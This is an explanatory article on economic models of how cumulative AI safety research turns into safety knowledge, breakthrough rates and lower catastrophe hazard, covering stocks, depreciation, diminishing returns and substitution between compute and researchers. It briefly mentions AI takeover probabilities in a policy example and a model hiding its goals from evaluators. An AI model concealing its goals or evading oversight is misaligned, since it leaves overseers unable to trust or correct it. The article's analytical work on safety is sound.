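# Models of how AI safety progress depends on cumulative safety research investment

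## What it means to model safety research as a stock

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It covers alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside them) and testing. Over the past several years, economists, philosophers and advisers to charitable funders have tried to model this research mathematically. They mostly want to know how much to spend on safety, when to spend it, and whether slowing AI development would allow enough extra research to justify the delay.

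Many of these models assume that safety research accumulates. Money, researchers' time or computing power ("compute") goes into research each month, some of what people learn is retained, and the total built up by a given date helps determine how safe the world is on that date. A year of early work therefore protects every later year, whereas if only current effort counted, a funder could wait until the danger was close.

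### Stocks and flows

Suppose the farms around a lake release 10 tonnes of phosphorus into it each year. That is a flow, a quantity per unit of time. The phosphorus in the water at any moment is a stock, the amount that has built up from the flow minus what has left. If a tenth of the stock washes out each year, the stock rises from zero towards 100 tonnes, where outflow matches inflow, and gets halfway there in about seven years. If the farms stop releasing phosphorus once the lake is near that level, the flow drops to zero immediately, but the lake still holds about 90 tonnes a year later.

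In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, De Zeeuw and Zemel model pollution by this same rule, with the stock growing by the inflow and shrinking by a fixed share of itself. They also make the risk of harm depend on the stock. The more phosphorus a lake holds, the more likely it is to tip into eutrophication, the runaway growth of algae that chokes other life.

Safety research fits the same template with the sign reversed, since here the stock protects. The chain has four links:

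investment → cumulative effort → safety knowledge → a breakthrough, or a lower risk

Investment, $I$, is the flow, for example the compute that a company's safety teams use in a month. Cumulative effort, $E$, is all of it so far:

$$E(t) = \int_0^t I(u)\,du$$

A laboratory that has employed 20 safety researchers for three years has a cumulative effort, $E$, of 60 researcher-years. Its useful knowledge may not have grown in proportion, because the last few researchers may have added less than the first few, and findings about a model that nobody runs any more may have stopped being useful. Modellers therefore often track safety knowledge, $S$, separately from effort, and call the share of $S$ that stops being useful each year depreciation. Some then assume that a larger $S$ raises the chance of a breakthrough, and others assume that it lowers the chance of a disaster.

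### From a rate to a probability

The last link needs the idea of a rate of arrival. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, defines it for a firm seeking a discovery as the rate at which the discovery comes at a given moment, if it has not come already. The same definition works for disasters.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a small example in which the event is a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Let the rate be 0.01 a month and let it stay there for a year. Over twelve months it adds up to 0.12. This sum is the cumulative hazard, $H$, and the probability that the event has happened by the end of the year is

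$$1 - e^{-H} = 1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.11,$$

or about 11 percent.

The probability for the year is about 11 percent rather than 12 because the event can strike in a later month only if it has not struck already. The chance of getting through one month is about 0.99, so the chance of getting through twelve in a row is about 0.99 to the twelfth power, or 0.886. The exponential does the same calculation with the year divided into ever shorter intervals. The correction matters more as the total grows. Ten years at 0.01 a month add up to 1.2, but the probability is about 70 percent. A single month at a rate of 1.2 would give the same total and the same probability. Rates, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1, and the rate in Gan's illustrative scenario for unregulated AI development ends at about 1.2.

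Rates from separate sources also add. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes capping the existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment) from each leading AI company, for example at 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran at that cap for a year, their rates would sum to 0.03 a month, or 0.36 over the year, which would mean a 30 percent chance of catastrophe within the year.

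Two rates turn up in models of AI safety, and they pull in opposite directions. The breakthrough rate, $b$, is the chance per unit of time that a safety breakthrough arrives, a breakthrough being a discrete advance that solves or sharply reduces a safety problem. People want it high. The catastrophe rate, $c$, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, and people want it low. The notation in the literature is no help. Gan writes the Greek letter λ for the catastrophe rate, while Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, writes λ for the speed at which safety research succeeds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the board.)

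A made-up example shows why it is worth separating research that makes present systems less dangerous from research towards a breakthrough. Suppose a breakthrough would end the danger for good, and that the monthly rates of breakthrough and catastrophe are $b = 0.02$ and $c = 0.01$. The probability that the breakthrough comes first is $b/(b+c)$, or about 67 percent. Doubling the breakthrough rate or halving the catastrophe rate would raise this to 80 percent, but halving the catastrophe rate reduces risk more in the first year. The chance of catastrophe within twelve months falls from 10.1 percent to 5.2 percent if the catastrophe rate is halved, and to 9.0 percent if the breakthrough rate is doubled. This is because research on present systems lowers the risk immediately, while research towards a breakthrough has no effect on it until the breakthrough comes.

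### Three pictures of safety progress

Modellers have described the output of safety research in three ways: as breakthroughs that arrive at random, as progress toward finishing a fixed amount of work, and as smooth gains without breakthroughs.

If breakthroughs arrive at random, more research raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it by any given date. Suppose ten researchers together have a breakthrough rate of 0.1 a year. After five years the total is 0.5 and the chance that they have succeeded is 39 percent; after ten years it is 63 percent. They might succeed in the first week, or never. Kapelko's model of a race between AI companies has this form. It extends a model by Tan (2025), in which the chance that a company can deploy its system safely after a period $\tau$ of safety research is $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$, with λ constant. Kapelko lets λ rise in proportion to the money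 that has gone into an alignment fund, with no separate step for what researchers learned from that funding. Kapelko calls λ a learning rate, and the curve could be read as steady learning with diminishing returns. It could equally be read as the chance that a single random event has happened by time $\tau$, because the formula is exactly the same.

The fixed-work idea is that a safety problem contains a definite quantity of labour. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* has the cleanest version: a problem has a difficulty $D$, and people solve it completely once they have spent $D$ resources on it and not at all before. Ten researchers who face a problem of 100 researcher-years have nothing to show after five years and are done after ten. Of course nobody knows $D$ beforehand, and this ignorance smooths the curve. Say the difficulty lies somewhere between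 10 and 1,000 researcher-years, with every doubling inside that range equally likely. The chance of success by 100 researcher-years is then

$$\frac{\ln(100/10)}{\ln(1000/10)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

When a problem takes a fixed but unknown amount of work, the probability of solving it rises with effort, much as it does when breakthroughs arrive at random. But a decade of failure then shows that the problem was not one of the easy ones, whereas if breakthroughs arrive at random at a known, constant rate, it doesn't change the chance of success in the coming year.

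Assuming that safety requires a fixed amount of work has harsher implications when there is a deadline. The spending model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that people must complete an unknown amount of research before AGI arrives, on a date that is also unknown. All is well if they finish in time, but otherwise humanity dies out, so completing nine tenths of the research achieves no more than doing none.

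When gains are smooth, safety research has no single moment of success. Each addition to safety knowledge lowers the catastrophe rate by a percentage of its current level. If 100 researcher-years halve the rate, 50 researcher-years cut it by 29 percent, and a second 100 halve what remains. The rate never reaches zero. Chance affects only whether a catastrophe happens, not how the research progresses.

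Most recent models of AI risk assume that safety research yields smooth gains. Gan's does, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same kind of stock, so that a year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Modellers probably assume smooth growth partly because it is convenient. It lets them compute in advance how much knowledge there will be on any date, and a regulator can turn that number into a target. But such a model can't represent research that yields nothing for years and then a great deal at once. Better monitoring of deployed systems plausibly does come in small instalments, but a method that reliably aligns AI much more capable than its makers might not, and a model that uses one smooth curve for both averages over this difference.

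### Where the models come from

One of the older sources is the economics of patent races. Around 1980, Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum wrote models in which a firm's chance of making a discovery depends only on its current research. Economists call such races memoryless, because a firm with ten years of work behind it has no advantage over a newcomer. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that this is hardly a race, since nobody can get ahead. In their own first example, the chance of discovery depends only on a stock of experience, measured as total time spent on research, and today's spending helps only by adding to that stock. If the prize cannot support two firms, any head start is then enough to drive the rival out. Other economists of the period anticipated the fixed-work idea with models that left out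 chance entirely, in which a small lead was just as decisive.

Doraszelski's model combines current effort and accumulated knowledge in one formula and lets the knowledge decay, as it does when experienced staff leave. In the model, the firm that is behind may work harder than the leader. One motivating case is the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date up from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. Safety modellers have borrowed the model's equations more than its conclusions, which seems right because a safety advance can also protect rivals, whereas a patent shuts them out.

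The catastrophe side comes from environmental economics, where economists since the 1970s have modelled disasters whose likelihood depends on a stock that people control. *Resource management under catastrophic threats* surveys these models and sorts them by what triggers the event, what happens afterwards and what form the damage takes, all of which strongly affect the best response. For example, De Zeeuw and Zemel find that if pollution might suddenly become more damaging, the best policy is to pollute less from the start. But if the threat is a "doomsday" that would wipe out all value, and it arrives at a constant rate nobody can influence, it is better to pollute more, because the future may never come and so justifies less sacrifice. If people's actions do affect the doomsday rate, the best policy can be to pollute either more or less.

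Models of AI risk usually concern something close to doomsday, and safety research is one of the main ways people can change the rate. Gan adds safety research as a second stock, which draws on the same compute that advances AI capability. The economist Charles Jones has asked how much society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI.

System dynamics is a looser version of this approach. Analysts draw stocks, flows and feedback loops as a diagram and use software to simulate the result. In 2026, researchers built such a model of pausing AI, in which safety research has a modest role. More capable AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, which raises people's capacity to control AI, but it also makes the systems more dangerous. Safety work acts as a brake in this loop and competes with capability growth. The main variables run from 0 to 1 and change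 continuously, so the model has no discrete breakthroughs and represents even headline accidents as a smooth "incident rate". Much of the rest concerns politics, including public anger, lobbying and the delay before governments act. The researchers checked the model against their own sense of plausible outcomes and left systematic tests of its settings for later. The diagram is useful for seeing which factors affect which others, but it gives no basis for estimating how much protection a year of research provides.

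Charitable funders can earn a return on money they do not spend, so they have to weigh a stock of capital against a stock of research. Researchers built several models of this tradeoff in the early 2020s. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool for computing the best spending schedule. They started from work on "patient" philanthropists, who invest now in order to give more later, and from extensions in which the level of existential risk changes over time or funders must divide resources between direct work and building a movement.

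By 2026 regulators had become the intended audience. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project followed about a week later with four domestic options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research (for example, 25 percent for the research), a limit on using the newest models to do AI research, and the monthly cap on risk. Its worked example covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under risk caps.

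The group chose those numbers as examples, and Gan then fitted a model to them. Bostrom (2026), who also allows for safety progress, finds that for many settings it is best to move quickly to AGI capability and pause briefly before full deployment. How long any pause should last depends heavily on how much safety an extra month of research produces, which, as Gan notes, nobody has measured in units of hazard.

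## How effort becomes safety knowledge, and how knowledge is lost

Safety knowledge need not grow in proportion to effort. Economists who study growth face the same difficulty with technology, and their standard equation carries over to safety with little change:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,I^{p}\,S^{q} - \delta S$$

As before, $S$ is safety knowledge and $I$ is investment. The constant $a$ sets how productive research is in general. The power $p$ allows for people duplicating each other's work, and the power $q$ for earlier findings making later ones easier or harder. The last term is depreciation, at a yearly rate $\delta$. (Economists usually write λ for $p$.)

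Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995, without the depreciation term, to describe total factor productivity. This is the part of economic output that the amount of labour and machinery can't explain. Economists have since applied the equation to computer hardware, farming and medicine, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

### Crowded research

Doubling the number of researchers doubles what they find in a month if $p$ is 1, but increases it by only 41 percent if $p$ is 0.5. Economists call the shortfall "stepping on toes". For example, two laboratories might each spend a year building much the same test for deceptive behaviour. A field that grows quickly may also have to hire less able people, which would produce the same shortfall in the figures.

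Estimates of $p$ vary a lot. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, which would mean that doubling resources raises output by only 15 percent. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Other economists assume values of 0.75 or 1.

If $p$ is below 1, the timing of the work matters as well as the amount. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, nothing depreciates, and earlier findings neither help nor hinder. A hundred researchers working for one year produce 10 units of knowledge (taking $a$ as 1), while ten researchers working for ten years produce about 32. Cumulative effort, $E$, is 100 researcher-years in both cases.

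So effort only adds up under fairly strict conditions. If $p = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, and $q$ is below 1, the equation has the solution

$$S^{1-q} = S_0^{1-q} + (1-q)\,a\,E,$$

where $S_0$ is the knowledge at the start. Only the total, $E$, appears in it, so a rushed programme and a slow one end up in the same place. A model that uses cumulative effort as a stand-in for knowledge is assuming that nobody duplicates anybody's work and that no finding goes out of date.

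### What earlier findings do for later ones

Earlier work can make later work easier. An interpretability tool that one team builds to study a single model may save the next ten teams months of effort, and in that case $q$ is positive. But researchers also tend to fix the easiest problems first, which leaves the hard ones for later. Economists call this "fishing out", and if it outweighs the help from earlier work, $q$ is negative.

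Past knowledge can also affect new research indirectly. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), better technology raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more research, so the total effect of past knowledge differs from its direct effect. It's not obvious that safety has an equivalent, since funding might rise after an alarming result about deception but fall after a reassuring one.

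When $q$ is between 0 and 1, earlier findings help later research, but a team of constant size can't keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate. With $q = 0.5$ and steady investment, knowledge eventually grows with the square of time. It doubles between year 10 and year 14, then takes until year 20 to double again. At $q = 1$ the same team would produce exponential growth, and above 1 the growth rate would keep rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this threshold to define self-sustaining acceleration in AI. Past estimates for AI algorithms fall below it unless one adds the feedback from AI systems doing the research.

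For $q$ below 1, the equation gives a simple rule for the long run. Leave out depreciation and divide both sides by $S$. The growth rate of knowledge is then

$$g_S = a\,I^{p}\,S^{q-1}.$$

Let investment grow at a steady rate $g$. The factor $I^p$ grows at $pg$, while the factor $S^{q-1}$ shrinks at $(1-q)g_S$. The growth rate of knowledge stays constant only if these two cancel, which happens when

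$$g_S = \frac{p\,g}{1-q}.$$

The growth of knowledge also moves towards this rate by itself. If knowledge grows faster than this, the second factor shrinks faster than the first grows, so growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth speeds up.

If $p = 0.75$, $q = -0.5$ and investment grows at 40 percent a year, compounded continuously, then knowledge grows at 0.75 × 40 / 1.5 = 20 percent a year. Over a decade, investment rises about 55-fold and knowledge about 7-fold. If $q$ were +0.5 instead, knowledge would grow at 60 percent a year and rise about 400-fold. The growth of knowledge therefore depends heavily on $q$, which nobody has estimated for safety research.

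### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The main evidence on these powers comes from other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers working to raise it. In the US, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the economy's productivity growth has, if anything, slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

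Bloom and colleagues work out how steeply returns diminish by comparing the fall in research productivity with the growth in output. For chips, research productivity falls by about 7 percent a year while density grows by 35 percent, and 7/35 is 0.2. This ratio is $1-q$ in the notation above, because they set $p$ to 1. The table gives some of their results, and its last column applies each one to a field whose research effort grows at 40 percent a year.

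| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | $1-q$ | Knowledge growth if effort grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 12% |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 200% |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 6% to 9% |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 6% to 11% |
| Listed firms (sales) | −11.1% | 1.1 | 36% |

Research productivity is falling in almost every series they examined, though one of their two measures for cotton shows it rising 1.3 percent a year. Chips have only mild diminishing returns, but research productivity there has fallen quickly because firms have put so many researchers into the work.

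Long-run data of this kind determine the ratio $p/(1-q)$ much more precisely than they do either power alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the economy-wide figure as 3.1 with $p = 1$, and then uses 2.4 with $p = 0.75$. The ratios are 0.32 and 0.31, so the two versions predict almost the same growth from steadily rising effort. But if research effort jumped tenfold overnight, output would at first rise tenfold with $p = 1$ and only 5.6-fold with $p = 0.75$. The difference matters if AI systems start doing safety research in large numbers, since the field would then be far from steady growth.

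Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen depends on what counts as one idea. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose more than 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is convenient, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

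The problem is worse for safety, which has no obvious unit. Imagine a team of constant size that halves the catastrophe rate every year. If $S$ counts halvings, the team adds one a year and $q$ is 0. If $S$ is the factor by which the catastrophe rate has fallen, it doubles every year and $q$ is 1. Anyone who borrows a value of $q$ from another field therefore has to say which scale it belongs to and how a unit on that scale changes the catastrophe rate.

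The other reply, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), links US patents to census records covering all private firms with employees. It finds that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with a 0.26 percent increase in its patents at the start of the period and a 0.48 percent increase towards the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth didn't weaken either. The growth that patents don't explain fell, perhaps because firms now learn less from each other's ideas. The estimates aren't causal, and many ideas never become patents.

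I would be a mistake to treat this as a refutation for safety purposes.

People want safety research to reduce risk, an outcome more like economic growth than a patent count. A field could publish more papers per dollar every year even as each reduction in risk became harder to achieve.

Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, averaged published estimates of how past knowledge affects new knowledge and got a value for $q$ just below 1. The economy-wide figure from Bloom and colleagues implies about −2.4. Part of the gap is probably because studies measure output differently. Long-run growth is very sensitive to $q$ when $q$ is near 1. Raising $q$ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the long-run growth rate of knowledge.

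### Can more people finish sooner?

The equation also assumes that, for any positive $p$, enough investment can produce a given amount of knowledge as quickly as anyone likes. Nate Soares, who has long worked on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that alignment works this way.

Soares asks whether researchers "stack", meaning that a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Soares reports trying several ways to get people who can lead research to push in one direction, without success, because each tends to follow a separate vision of how to solve the problem. In a deliberately crude model, every vision would work, but only after 30 years of study along its own path, so the solution comes 30 years after the first researcher starts, however many others join.

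A second toy model combines both kinds of work. In it, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do side by side. The other 100 divide into four pieces that can also be done side by side, but each takes 25 years however many people work on it. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, and even 4,000 could not finish sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces, even if the project also completes the other 900 person-years of work. Soares uses the model to argue against researchers who justify advancing AI capability by saying their work advances alignment more.

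Soares puts observing the behaviour of present systems towards the parallel end, since many people can do it at once. Building a theory of minds or of optimisation is at the sequential end, because it may require someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity. Sometimes a field has to wait for a generation that grew up with the old framework and can see past it.

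Several people replied that more researchers can try more directions. Most directions probably lead nowhere, and nobody knows which until someone tries them. If one in ten is fruitful, a single attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, while ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Visions may also differ in how long they take. Suppose each takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. On average, one vision then takes 30 years, the quickest of four takes 18, and the quickest of nineteen takes 12. Extra people help a good deal, though less than they would if their work stacked, and the wait can't fall below 10 years however many there are.

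The chess program Stockfish is a small real example of a new direction succeeding. Erdil and colleagues tracked the fall in the computation it needed to reach a given standard of play from 2013 to 2024. Progress was mostly gradual, but it jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks.

Another reply was that Soares's failures may have had more to do with management than with alignment. Good researchers aren't necessarily good at coordinating other people, and hardly any large project speeds up in proportion to its staff. This seems fair, and it explains why $p$ is below 1 in most fields, but it doesn't show that alignment lacks a sequential core. That depends mainly on how much of the problem needs new concepts. Someone who expects testing and repair of existing systems to be enough can reasonably count researcher-years, whereas someone who expects to need a new theory should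 focus more on calendar time.

### What counts as investment

Models differ in which inputs add to the stock of safety knowledge. In some, the input is the number of researchers or the money spent on their pay, and in others it is compute. In Tan's model of a race between companies, the only input is the length of the research period, which makes sense if the size of the effort is fixed or if the work is mostly sequential.

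The choice changes the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates for all work at leading AI companies, not only safety. Total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues combine inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. If a third of the budget went on staff growing 2.5-fold a year and the rest on compute growing 3.3-fold, combined effort would grow about threefold a year. They found no public data on how much compute companies spend running AI systems as researchers.

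Deciding whom to count is just as hard. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. A safety modeler could count only people with "alignment" in their job title, or add everyone in machine learning whose work on reliability also helps safety. The narrow count would make safety research look less productive, because effort would appear to grow faster for the same progress.

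Once an AI can fully replace a human researcher, compute can be used to add research labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models total research labour after that point as the number of humans plus the number of AI copies a company can run, so more compute or better algorithms mean more workers. If those workers also think faster than people, they could shorten some of the sequential work that worries Soares, at least where it consists of thinking, but they couldn't speed up an experiment that has to run for six months.

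### When human judgment is scarce

Until AI can replace human researchers entirely, compute is only useful in combination with people who choose the questions and decide what the results mean. How far extra compute can make up for a shortage of such people depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort $F$, made from compute $K$ and labour $L$:

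$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. To apply the formula to safety, let $L$ be human judgment, and let $F$ take the place of $I$ in the knowledge equation. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs replace each other fairly easily. When it is below 1, each needs the other, and effort has a ceiling however much compute a company buys. With equal weights and $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula reduces to

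$$F = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}.$$

Start with one unit of each input and increase only the compute:

| Compute | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

If compute is a poor substitute for researchers, the first tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles research effort, and further increases add almost nothing. One more good researcher would then increase research effort by more than another data centre would.

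Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ for AI research in general. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of compute to staff between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gives 2.58, which implies easy substitution. A second model, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest systems, gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies almost no substitution. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The estimates leave the question open, and they cover labour of all kinds, not just the judgment needed in safety research.

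The ceiling can also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks that need each other, some of which only humans can do, and lets the human-only share shrink as AI improves. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and compute for the other tasks is unlimited. If a fifth of the tasks need humans, the ceiling is 25 times what the same people could achieve alone. If only a tenth do, it is 100 times. Halving the human share quadruples the ceiling because half as many tasks are limited by human labor and each of them gets twice as many people.

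Safety research may depend on human work for longer than other research does. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. It is hard to check whether a model is hiding its goals, and a developer has good reason not to let the suspected model judge itself. AI could then speed up testing and coding while judging the results stays slow, so progress would surge and then stall.

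### Knowledge that goes out of date

Depreciation, the last term of the equation, probably affects algorithms too. Whitfill and Wu note that methods that suited GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. A test that exposes dishonest answers in one model may miss them in a successor that reasons differently, and a filter against one style of attack loses its value once attackers switch to another.

When investment is steady and $q$ is below 1, depreciation eventually stops the stock from growing, just as the outflow did for the phosphorus in the lake. Setting the change in $S$ to zero gives the ceiling:

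$$S^{*} = \left(\frac{a\,I^{p}}{\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}.$$

Suppose 20 researchers each add one unit of knowledge a year, without duplication, and earlier findings neither help nor hinder new work. If a fifth of the stock goes out of date each year, it can grow to at most 20/0.2, or 100 units. Starting from nothing, the researchers reach half of that limit in three and a half years and 86 percent in ten. After that, they still add 20 units a year, but most of these replace knowledge that has gone out of date. If they all stopped, nearly half the knowledge would be gone in three years.

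A 1 percent increase in investment raises the ceiling by $p/(1-q)$ percent, the same ratio that determines long-run growth. If investment keeps growing, the stock grows at the same long-run rate as it would without depreciation, but from a lower level. In the earlier case, where knowledge grew at 20 percent a year, losing a fifth of the stock each year would leave it at about 63 percent of its level without depreciation.

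All this treats $\delta$ as a constant, which is doubtful for AI. Findings probably go out of date because new systems replace old ones, so the loss depends on the pace of development. If each generation of models makes a fifth of safety knowledge useless, one generation a year means losing 20 percent annually, and two a year means losing 36 percent. Experiments could partly settle how much knowledge carries over from one generation to the next. If obsolescence does follow the pace of development, slowing down would preserve existing knowledge and give researchers time to learn more. In the example of the 20 researchers, cutting the yearly loss from 20 percent to 5 percent would raise the ceiling from 100 units to 400, provided they could still learn as much without newer systems to study.

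## From accumulated research to the chance of a breakthrough

To predict when a breakthrough will come, a modeller needs a formula that calculates the breakthrough rate, $b$, from effort or knowledge. The choice matters because the candidate formulas differ in how past research affects $b$. After ten years of research without a breakthrough, $b$ could be the same as on the first day, higher because researchers have learned a lot, or lower because the problem has turned out to be hard.

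No model of AI risk seems to include a discrete safety breakthrough whose rate depends on cumulative safety compute. Modellers therefore have to borrow formulas from the theory of research and development (R&D), mostly from patent races, and from work on how to prioritise problems of unknown difficulty.

### When only current work counts

The simplest formula is the memoryless one from the early patent-race models, which makes the rate proportional to current investment:

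$$b = \lambda I$$

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm chooses its investment once. Its completion date is random, but a larger investment makes an early date more likely. Reinganum lets firms change their spending during the race, since a rival might win at any moment.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.005 per researcher-year, so that 20 researchers have a breakthrough rate of 0.1 a year. If their laboratory closes for a year and then reopens, it loses only that year's chance of success.

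Cumulative effort, $E$, still appears in the probability of having succeeded by a given date, because the rates add up to $\lambda E$:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda E}$$

After 200 researcher-years of work, the chance of a breakthrough is 63 percent, whether the work took two years or twenty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) justifies a similarly shaped curve by diminishing returns to safety research, but in this model the curve flattens only because the problem can be solved just once.

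The memoryless formula is appropriate only if each month's work is a fresh attempt and failed attempts produce nothing that helps later ones. This is roughly true of a search through a very large pool of unrelated ideas, a fixed share of which work. It is a poor description of interpretability research, where researchers keep reusing each other's tools.

### When past work counts

Doraszelski adds a stock of knowledge. In the notation used so far, the model has two equations:

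$$\frac{dS}{dt} = I - \delta S$$

$$b = \lambda I + \gamma S^{\psi}$$

Doraszelski writes $u$ for current effort, $z$ for knowledge and $h$ for the rate. The first equation is the earlier knowledge equation with $a = p = 1$ and $q = 0$. In the second, $\lambda$ measures how much current effort helps, $\gamma$ how much past effort helps, and $\psi$ how the benefit changes as the stock grows. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the memoryless formula.

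If the breakthrough rate of the same 20 researchers depends only on accumulated knowledge, with $\lambda = 0$, $\gamma = 0.001$, $\psi = 1$ and no depreciation, it starts at zero and rises by 0.02 each year. The chance of success is 22 percent after five years and 63 percent after ten, compared with 39 percent and 63 percent in the memoryless example. Accumulation therefore shifts the chance of success towards later years. If a fifth of the knowledge goes out of date each year, the 100-unit ceiling on the stock keeps the rate below 0.1.

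Doraszelski offers two interpretations of $S$. In the first, $S$ is what an organisation has learned, and depreciation is what it forgets when people leave. In the second, $S$ is the number of experiments in progress, and depreciation is the rate at which they finish. Suppose a laboratory grows bacterial cultures that take about two years to give a result, and 2 percent of them succeed. With 40 cultures growing, about 20 finish each year, so the breakthrough rate is 0.4 a year.

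The two interpretations have different implications when funding stops. In the formula, $\gamma S^{\psi}$ stays positive even if nobody is working. That makes sense for cultures that are still growing, but a laboratory with no staff can't make a discovery from its archives. A modeller using the learning interpretation might do better to multiply the two inputs, as in $b = \kappa I S^{\psi}$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. Breakthroughs would then stop when work stopped, and anyone who resumed the work later would start from whatever knowledge had survived.

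Accumulation also changes how much effort people choose to put in. An extra dollar of research raises the chance of an immediate discovery and adds to the stock that will help later. But in Doraszelski's model, a firm tends to cut its effort as its stock grows, because its past work already gives it a good chance of winning. If AI companies behaved the same way, lower spending later would offset some of the benefit of early safety research.

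Doraszelski's term for past effort covers the linear and power forms. Logarithmic and saturating forms are natural alternatives for someone who expects returns to diminish more sharply:

| Form | Contribution of knowledge to $b$ | If $S$ doubles | What one must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\gamma S$ | It doubles | Every finding adds the same chance |
| Power | $\gamma S^{\psi}$ | It rises by a factor of $2^{\psi}$ | Findings reinforce each other ($\psi > 1$), or the most useful come first ($\psi < 1$) |
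| Logarithmic | $\gamma \ln(1 + S/S_0)$ | It gains about $0.69\gamma$ once $S$ is large | Each doubling of knowledge helps equally |
| Saturating | $b_{\max}\,S/(S + S_h)$ | It nearly doubles at first, then barely changes | Something other than knowledge sets a limit |

In the table, $S_0$ sets where the logarithm starts to flatten, and $S_h$ is the stock at which the saturating form reaches half its maximum.

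A power above 1 is plausible if breakthroughs come from combining findings. Ten findings make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which corresponds to a $\psi$ of about 2. With a power below 1, the marginal productivity of knowledge is infinite when the stock is zero. This causes a computational difficulty for Doraszelski, who makes the slope at zero finite by replacing $S^{\psi}$ with $(S+\tilde{S})^{\psi} - \tilde{S}^{\psi}$, where $\tilde{S}$ is a positive constant.

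In practice, it is hard to tell a logarithmic curve from a saturating one. According to *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, if the promise of different lines of inquiry ranges over many orders of magnitude, total progress has a ceiling even when insights add up, but it looks much like logarithmic progress over a wide range of effort. The paper's argument is about the amount of progress, but the same difficulty applies to the rate of breakthroughs. Progress in a field could follow a logarithmic curve for years before reaching a point where more research hardly helps.

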